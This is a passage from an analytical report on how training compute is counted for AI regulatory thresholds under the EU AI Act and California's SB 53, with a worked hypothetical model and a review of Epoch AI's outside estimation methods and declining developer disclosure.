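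Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model never have to do this calculation, because the EU doesn't treat them as providers of a general-purpose model. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

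Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reported that the spring 2025 draft set the limit at a third of a fixed number. For ordinary general-purpose models, the limit would have been a third of 10^22, or about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A fixed limit would have been tougher on companies that modify large models. Training on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with a billion parameters but 2.4 × 10^23 for one with 400 billion, so only the company modifying the larger model would have exceeded the limit. The difference between the two companies is smaller when the limit is relative to the original model's compute.

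The modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't

These substitutes are usually much stricter than the real limit. If the original model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^24, fifty times the substitute. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original model's training compute, and for an open model it can often find the parameter and token counts needed to do so.

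Thomson Reuters' larger legal model shows how much can depend on that estimate. The company reported using 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to modify Qwen3.5-397B, well above the substitute for a model without systemic risk. Qwen has 17 billion active parameters, so the modification would exceed a third of its training compute only if Qwen was trained on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. If the company actually used half the compute it reported, as the token budget suggests, that cutoff would be under 7 trillion tokens.

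A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and carry out its own risk assessment.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it with a further 2.5 × 10^24. The combined total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't count as a provider under that rule, and the first company isn't responsible for changes that others make independently. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that the modification changed the model significantly.

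### Cursor's coding models

When the Commission published its guidelines, it expected few modifications to pass the one-third limit. A prominent candidate appeared in March 2026. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, confirmed that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Users had already spotted references to Kimi. Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote in a post, reproduced by Dataconomy, that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times the original model's compute, or about nine times the limit.

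*Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's share of the compute was 85% for Composer 2.5, which followed in May. That share is nearly six times the compute used for the original model.

These shares also imply that the models' total training compute could exceed 10^25 FLOP. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Composer 2's total would exceed the threshold if Kimi K2.5 was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens, and Composer 2.5's total would exceed it at about 8 trillion. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

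But Robinson didn't specify whether the quarter referred to operations, chip-hours or money. Much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning, where chip time can greatly overstate operations, as it did for Olmo 3. A ninefold overstatement would bring Composer 2 down to the one-third limit. Cursor would need to count operations to know whether it is a provider. It could also argue that a coding model is too specialised to be general-purpose.

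### California's rule and the problem of variants

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. Its compute total covers both the original training run and later modifications, but the text is unclear about how this applies when another company trained the original model.

Suppose a small firm uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In the EU, the firm would need to use more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. In California, the modified model's total is above 10^26, so on a literal reading the firm has trained a frontier model and must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. A court might decide that a firm that adds so little compute hasn't "trained" the model within the meaning of the law. Casper and colleagues note that SB 1047, the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by setting a separate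 threshold for further training of a model that was already covered.

Developers also release many variants of their own models, such as fast, reasoning and coding versions. Under the Frontier Model Forum's brief, they would report only the best one in each period. The European Commission instead treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply duties to whole model families, but don't propose a rule.

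The Commission's approach saves providers from starting again with each update, but it leaves the total for parallel variants unclear. If a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the provider made five variants with 10^24 each, the total for any single variant is 7 × 10^24. The guidelines call all of these one model, and adding up all its training compute would give 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. The general rule counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training one variant adds nothing to the capabilities of another. The lower figure therefore seems right unless the provider later merges the variants.

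## One model counted under each set of rules

The counting rules differ mostly in how they count work done around the main training run, so their effect depends on how much of that work a developer does. The example below applies them to a hypothetical language model of a plausible size for a company training close to the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The invented model

The model has 100 billion active parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 14 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic data. The developer generated 5 trillion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model that it built and never released, then kept the best fifth.

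In reinforcement learning, the new model generated 2 trillion tokens of rollouts. A 50-billion-parameter model scored all of them, and the developer trained on half. The developer also recomputed all activations during pre-training to save memory, and it trained and abandoned a separate version with a different design.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
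| Generating rollouts | 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 4 × 10^23 |
| Scoring rollouts | 2 × 50 billion × 2 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| Training on rollouts | 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 5 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
| Training the generating model | 6 × 200 billion × 25 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned run | 6 × 100 billion × about 4.2 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
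| Recomputation in pre-training | 2 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 2.8 × 10^24 |

To keep the sums simple, the example ignores attention, prompts and evaluations. The scoring model is an open model the company downloaded for free, so its training doesn't count under any of the rules.

### The totals

The next table gives the amounts each set of rules would count, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is therefore 10.

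| Work | Parameter updates only | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Training on rollouts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating rollouts | 0 | Not mentioned | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scoring rollouts | 0 | Not mentioned | 0.2 | 0 or 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0 | Not mentioned | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
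| Training the generating model | 0 | Not mentioned | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Abandoned run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Recomputation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **At least 9.0** | **9.6** | **11.4 or 11.6** | **46.9** |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |

The lowest total, 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, is close to the narrower count that the European Commission uses for models without systemic risk. The invented model therefore has two official figures, 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and a cumulative 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that compared the lower figure with the threshold would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to notify.

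The Commission's guidelines don't specify whether running a reward model to score outputs counts, so the cumulative total is 1.14 × 10^25 without scoring or 1.16 × 10^25 with it. Including scoring doesn't change this model's status, but it would raise the notified figure, rounded to two significant figures, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25.

The Commission's total also leaves out the training of the generating model, on the assumption that the exemption for parent models in distillation covers it. That assumption seems right, because the rule on synthetic data requires counting only the forward passes that produced the data. If the exemption didn't apply, the total would rise to at least 4.14 × 10^25.

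Erben and colleagues arrive at 9.6 × 10^24 because they count rollouts and scoring but not reusable synthetic data. Their annex could support a slightly lower figure, because it lets developers exclude operations whose outputs never feed into a gradient calculation for the released model. That could include the discarded half of the rollouts, and leaving out the generation and scoring of that half gives 9.3 × 10^24. Adding synthetic data generation, which recital 111 of the AI Act names, would instead raise their total to 1.16 × 10^25, the same as the Commission's figure with scoring.

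Their proposal to average two estimates could also push the model over the threshold by mistake. Suppose the developer bases its hardware estimate on counters inside the chips and forgets to subtract recomputation. The hardware figure for pre-training and reinforcement learning is then 1.24 × 10^25, and its geometric mean with 9.6 × 10^24 is about 1.09 × 10^25. Without that error, the same rules put the model below the threshold.

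### Where the Forum's brief gives no answer

The Frontier Model Forum clearly excludes the abandoned run and the recomputation. Its brief doesn't mention rollouts, scoring, synthetic data or the training of a model that generates data. A developer following it could reasonably report:

- 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only pre-training and training on rollouts
- 9.6 × 10^24 if it adds the generation and scoring of rollouts
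- 1.16 × 10^25 if it also adds the generation of synthetic data

The brief hints that the 3 × 10^25 FLOP would belong to the generating model alone, because the Forum treats models that never trained together as separate.

The Forum's 5% allowance for approximations doesn't settle how to treat the other items. Of the 9.6 × 10^24 total, generating rollouts makes up 4.2% and scoring them 2.1%. A developer could leave out either one and stay within 5%, but not both. Synthetic data generation is about 17% of the largest of the three totals, which is too much to leave out as an approximation.

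### The item that decides the result

Whether this model passes 10^25 FLOP depends on which rule is used and, among the narrower rules, on whether synthetic data generation is counted. Without it, the Commission's total would be 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9.6 × 10^24 with scoring.

Read literally, the Commission's rules exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, so the company could lower its compute count by publishing the dataset. The model and everything that went into it would stay the same.

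The company could also discard less of what it generates. At 4 × 10^11 operations per token, it can generate 1.5 trillion tokens, not 5 trillion, before the model reaches the 10^25 threshold. The model therefore stays below the threshold if the company keeps at least two thirds of those tokens. If scoring counts, the company can generate only 1 trillion tokens, and discarding a single sample would put the model over.

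The rule from Erben and colleagues, which lets developers skip detailed tracking of minor work, would work poorly here. Synthetic data generation is 17.5% of the Commission's total of 1.14 × 10^25, which is below the rule's 20% limit. If the Commission adopted that limit, the developer wouldn't have to track the one item that determines the model's status unless the regulator asked about it.

The total under Casper and colleagues' rules is much less sensitive. Training the generating model accounts for 64% of it, but the remaining 1.69 × 10^25 is still above the threshold. That remainder would be the total if the company had downloaded the generating model for free instead of building it. Dividing the generating model's training among several models that learned from its output wouldn't bring the total below the threshold either.

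If anything, 4.69 × 10^25 is low for a count of all project compute, because the invented company ran no small experiments and abandoned only one version. Real projects tend to do more of both. Chen and colleagues estimate that the final training run for Thomson's larger model cost less than $450,000, while all development cost about $40 million. The larger sum includes staff, outside experts and vendors, which a compute count would leave out. But most of it went to reusable research, engineering and experimentation, and someone would have to decide how much of the compute for that work to attribute to this model.

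### What the 30% margin can hide

For a reported 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission's 30% margin extends to 1.17 × 10^25. It therefore covers both of the Commission's possible totals:

| Actual total (FLOP) | Amount above the reported 9.0 × 10^24 | Error as a share of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 26.7% |
| 1.16 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 28.9% |
| 4.69 × 10^25 | 3.79 × 10^25 | 421% |

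A provider could leave out all its rollouts, scoring and synthetic data, report a figure below the threshold, and still be numerically within the margin, so the margin can also determine the model's status.

That wouldn't make the omission legitimate. A provider that knows it generated 5 trillion tokens would be applying the wrong definition, and 9.0 × 10^24 could hardly be its best judgement of the cumulative total. But a regulator who sees only the total can't tell this from an honest error. The provider's documented assumptions would show whether it had included the synthetic data.

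An honest provider can also forecast a total below the threshold and then exceed it. Suppose the company makes its estimate before pre-training, when it has generated little of the data and expects to keep 80% of it. It would plan to generate 1.25 trillion tokens, taking 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and forecast a total of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The data then turns out worse than expected, and the company keeps only 20%. The actual total is 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15% above the forecast and well within the margin. The company followed the right rule and made a reasonable guess, but it would still have to notify the Commission once it learned that the model would pass the threshold.

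### The same model at ten times the scale

If every item took ten times as much compute, all the totals would be above 10^25, and the choice of rule would no longer affect the model's status in the EU. But the totals would then fall on both sides of 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, so the choice would affect the model's status there.

| Rules | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
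| Parameter updates only | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | At least 9.0 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| European Commission | 1.14 or 1.16 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | 4.69 × 10^26 | Yes |

California's definition covers the original training run and later changes such as reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Pre-training and all reinforcement learning total 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Adding synthetic data generation raises the total to 1.16 × 10^26, which is above it.

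The result in California therefore depends on whether generating training data is part of the "original training run". A developer could argue that a run begins when training begins, and that the legislature would have named data generation if it had meant to count it. A regulator could reply that the law lists what the total includes but doesn't rule out counting anything else. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the law doesn't settle the point.

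At ten times the scale, the generating model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which alone exceeds California's threshold. If it meets the rest of the definition of a frontier model, the company is already a frontier developer, even though it never released the model. The count for the new model would then determine only whether the company must publish a frontier model's transparency report when it deploys the new model.

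The 30% margin applies at this scale too, so a reported 9.0 × 10^25 covers anything up to 1.17 × 10^26, including both of the Commission's totals. California's law has no such margin.

This matters for the EU because its 10^25 threshold may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review". Raising it to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would shift the dispute to larger models without making the counting rules any clearer.

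### How many real models could be affected

The choice between the narrower rules matters only for models quite close to a threshold. In the example, the Commission's total without scoring is about 1.27 times the figure for parameter updates. At that ratio, the choice would change whether a model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if its parameter updates took between about 7.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

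Counting all project compute affects a much wider range. That total is 5.2 times the figure for parameter updates, so the range starts at about 1.9 × 10^24. For a threshold of 10^26, both ranges are ten times higher.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives compute figures for four models. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B reported the figures for those models, and Epoch AI estimated the figures for the GPT models. The last column shows each figure multiplied by 5.2.

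| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | With the example's share of other project compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 |

None of the four models is in the narrow range for either threshold, but applying the multiplier for all project compute would move DeepSeek-V3 above 10^25 and the other three above 10^26. The multiplier comes from an invented project with a very compute-intensive generating model, so it is not evidence of how much compute these companies used. A developer that used no large in-house model to produce its data would have a much smaller multiplier.

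## What outside estimators such as Epoch AI can establish

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training compute, so public figures for these models usually come from outsiders. The largest collection is Epoch AI's database, which covers more than 3,700 models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts these figures and marks whether the developer reported each one or Epoch AI estimated it.

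### From reported figures to guesses

When a developer reports a training compute figure, Epoch AI uses it. Otherwise it prefers to multiply parameters by tokens, because an estimate from chips and running time usually requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators prefer the estimate from chips and running time. Both preferences make sense, because only the developer can measure its utilisation.

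If the developer publishes none of these inputs, Epoch AI uses statements by staff, reported costs, press reports and benchmark scores. The table gives examples from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

| Main evidence | Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Label on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Parameters and tokens | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 | High-precision |
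| Training time, available chips and company statements | Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | High-precision |
| Chips and training time, from secondhand reports | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Training cost and a cloud company's prices | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Similar models and the company's resources | o3 | None | Speculative |

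OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, shows where the guesses enter a hardware-based estimate. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s, but it gave neither the number format nor the utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s on that chip, and 30% utilisation:

(2,500 × 86,400) × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

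Epoch AI's assumptions about utilisation vary. Its documentation gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, but Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training in its 2026 comparison of companies' research spending. The midpoints are 40% and 25%, so compute estimates based on the same chip-hours would differ by a factor of 1.6.

Each database entry has a confidence label, which stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, in either direction. One label covers compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the most uncertain of the three. "Confident" is the top label, so a figure the developer reported exactly has the same nominal range as one that Epoch AI calculated with an assumed utilisation.

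An entry can lose the top label because of one missing detail. For example, MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is far less certain. The documentation uses it as an example of "Speculative", which would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold list gives it the milder label "Low-precision", which it does not define in numbers.

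### What Epoch AI's figure includes

Epoch AI's total for training compute includes pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data generation. If a developer builds on an existing model, the total also includes that model's training. A separate column records fine-tuning compute, so anyone comparing an entry with a legal total has to check whether Epoch's total already includes it.

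For the hypothetical model in the previous section, Epoch AI's sum would be about 9.0 × 10^24 or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how it treated rollouts, while the Commission's total would be at least 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider could therefore have to notify the Commission about a model that Epoch AI places below the threshold.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but doesn't settle the question of whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data.

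### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knows. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It then takes the median across all the tests.

To measure the error, Epoch AI removed models with known training compute from the data, estimated their compute from their scores, and compared the estimates with the true figures. For the last three rows of the table, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

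| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
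| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven score-based estimates were above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the models, Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model, both took less compute than that.

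Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works less well for newer models. Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so the method overestimates how much compute a recent model took. Epoch AI reduced this problem by using only comparison models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. Epoch AI also leaves out reasoning models, which include most of today's leading models, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use for each answer.

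Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are also less useful for regulation because legislators chose compute as a stand-in for capability, and these estimates add no information about capability beyond the scores themselves.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares the quality of their output. Users preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 to those from Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had more chips than Meta is assumed to have used, so Epoch AI lists Sora and Veo 2 as above the threshold but gives no compute figures for them.

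### Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is easy to estimate because Meta published the model's parameter and token counts. A detailed count adds 6% to the listed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and this is the main remaining uncertainty.

xAI disclosed much less about Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up. On another page, Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

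These two estimates are hard to reconcile. In 246 million hours, H100s could do at most 8.8 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so 5 × 10^26 implies 57% utilisation. At the 15% to 35% utilisation that Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere for pre-training, the total would be 1.3 × 10^26 to 3.1 × 10^26. If half the hours went to reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% utilisation, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could explain the 5 × 10^26 estimate, because it doubles the peak speed. Grok 4's training compute probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but the specific estimate of 5 × 10^26 deserves little confidence.

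Outside estimators need a baseline to turn a company's stated ratio into a compute estimate. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in Grok 4 as in Grok 3. Assuming pre-training compute stayed the same, the effect on the total depends on how much of Grok 3's compute went to reinforcement learning. If it was 1%, a tenfold increase would raise the total by 9%. If it was 10%, the total would rise by 90%.

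Epoch AI's own estimates for a model can differ widely when the developer discloses almost nothing, as with GPT-4.5. Its threshold list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed chip numbers and training times that imply between 4.6 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 15% to 35% utilisation. The midpoints of the inputs imply 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the listed figure.

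The comparison with GPT-5 also suggests that the listed figure for GPT-4.5 is too low. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than that figure. Yet it wrote in September 2025 that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute than GPT-5", although the exact numbers were uncertain. It argued that OpenAI had found reinforcement learning more productive than further pre-training and applied it to a smaller model. The ranking may well be right, since outsiders can sometimes tell which of two models is larger without knowing the size of either.

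Nearly every step in Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is a guess. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had taken 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP because that model resembled GPT-4. Opus 4 was larger and had almost certainly taken more compute, it reasoned, so it chose a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The listed figure is 1.5 × 10^26. The low end of the range is five times the EU threshold, but the range includes values both above and below California's threshold of 10^26.

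### Checks against later or separate evidence

Developers rarely publish a compute figure for a model that outsiders have already estimated, so there are few direct tests of Epoch AI's accuracy. The best one concerns the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The chip-hours show that Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used was far too high, by a factor of 9 to 18 if utilisation was 10% to 20%.

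That error changes the model's total by less than a fifth, because pre-training used much more compute and DeepSeek had published its inputs. The same mistake would be far more serious for a model whose training compute went mostly to reinforcement learning.

Inflection AI provided a weaker check on GPT-4 by stating that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Inflection-2.5 would have used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumed that the new model used at least as much compute as the old one. If that assumption and the 40% figure are right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 19% more than Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection couldn't measure a competitor's compute and may have relied on the same press reports as other outsiders.

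Outside estimators can also check a compute estimate against the reported training cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that no larger or more expensive model was involved, which would rule out distillation from a larger model. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money would buy 8.9 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation, or up to 3.6 × 10^25 at 40%. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate is 3.6 × 10^25, at the top of that range. The estimate may be too high, but Amodei's wording is too vague to prove it, or even to establish that the model passed 10^25 FLOP.

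### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It found them by reviewing releases from companies with enough chips, searching benchmark leaderboards for high scores and checking the most-downloaded large models. It doesn't count variants of one base model separately. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they reach it.

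Many of the 33 are uncertain too. Nine are labeled "High-precision", 14 "Low-precision" and 10 "Speculative". Eight of the 33 have no figure. Of the other 25, 13 are below 3 × 10^25, so they would fall under the threshold if their figures were three times too high. Some of those 13 are less doubtful than this suggests, such as Inflection-2, whose developer reported the figure directly.

The list also stops in mid-2025 and still describes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as in training. It includes only publicly disclosed models, so a company's undisclosed teacher model would not appear, however much compute its training used.

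Only two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose range starts below 10^26. Grok 4 appears on other Epoch AI pages, including an overview updated in 2026 that still lists it, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. According to the overview, frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest run by December 2026 would use nearly ten times as much compute as Grok 4, or about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 probably remains the largest known run because developers disclosed too little about later models, not because they stopped scaling.

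Forecasts fill part of the gap:

- Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.
- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.
- Erben and colleagues warned that, on aggressive projections, hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 by 2026.

These forecasts help a regulator plan its staffing, but they can't identify which models qualify. Without current estimates for individual models, nobody can easily check whether the forecasts came true.

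### Price, speed and knowledge

Outsiders can also try to infer a model's size and then use it in the 6PD formula. One approach uses the price and speed of the company's online service. A larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run, because the chips have to load more parameters for each token.

Epoch AI inferred that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters from its speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second and its price of $10 per million tokens, according to The Decoder. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI guessed around 400 billion, assuming that Anthropic charged a large markup. It called its estimates for closed models "rather uncertain". These estimates depend on the chips, the number of users served at once, the number format and the profit margin, none of which an outsider can see. Epoch AI can't measure the method's error for these models because their developers haven't published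 the sizes.

A newer approach estimates a model's parameter count by testing how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one that stores more rare facts should have more parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the specialism of a computer scientist with few citations. Li then related the scores of 93 open models to their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

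When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of models and within a factor of three for 86%. For a new model, the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate, which Li describes as wider than the uncertainty of price-and-speed methods. Those methods are uncertain by at least a factor of two, but nobody has tested them against known sizes on this scale.

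Knowledge tests have an advantage over ordinary benchmarks because their calibration shows little sign of going out of date. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement over time in factual knowledge for a given size. Better training methods can teach a small model to reason, but they apparently can't make it store many more unrelated facts. Models that refuse to answer when unsure look smaller than they are, so Li treats their results as lower bounds.

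The bigger problem for estimating compute is that, in mixture-of-experts models, scores on these tests follow total parameters more closely than the active parameters used in 6PD. Qwen3.5-397B has 23 times as many total parameters as active ones. An outsider who doesn't know the design could therefore estimate the total size well and still be far off on compute.

Even with the right parameter count, outside estimators don't know the number of training tokens. If GPT-4o had 200 billion active parameters, 10 trillion training tokens would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 40 trillion would give 4.8 × 10^25. The estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 on Epoch AI's list would require about 32 trillion tokens. That number is plausible, but estimators can't confirm it from the price or speed of the service.

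### Developers are disclosing less

Developers are disclosing less of the information needed for better estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Those are the main inputs for both estimation methods. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code.

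Missing data can also distort trends. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because leading developers stopped reporting them. Training compute can still be estimated independently, as Stanford HAI also notes, but with fewer disclosures, more of the estimates have to come from press reports and comparisons with other models.

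*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. Nine of these concern computing resources, including the compute for the final training run, the total compute including experiments, the hardware and the training time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

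The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 edition changed the questions and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, which reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024, gave no figure in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Stanford HAI also notes that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report and that Google published its Gemini 2.5 documentation late.

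Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little about its training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release open models, averaged 30 points, while IBM scored 95. An outsider can count an open model's parameters but can't determine the number of training tokens from its weights.

The decline can be reversed. Wan and colleagues note that in 2024 several companies disclosed their training FLOP and hardware for the first time after the index's researchers asked them to submit reports. The new state laws won't prompt similar disclosures of compute, since neither California nor New York requires developers to publish the figure.

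### What an outside estimate can settle

How much an estimate can establish depends on its uncertainty and its distance from the threshold. The table applies Epoch AI's confidence ranges to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Whole range above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Whole range below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
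| Likely (factor of 10) | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

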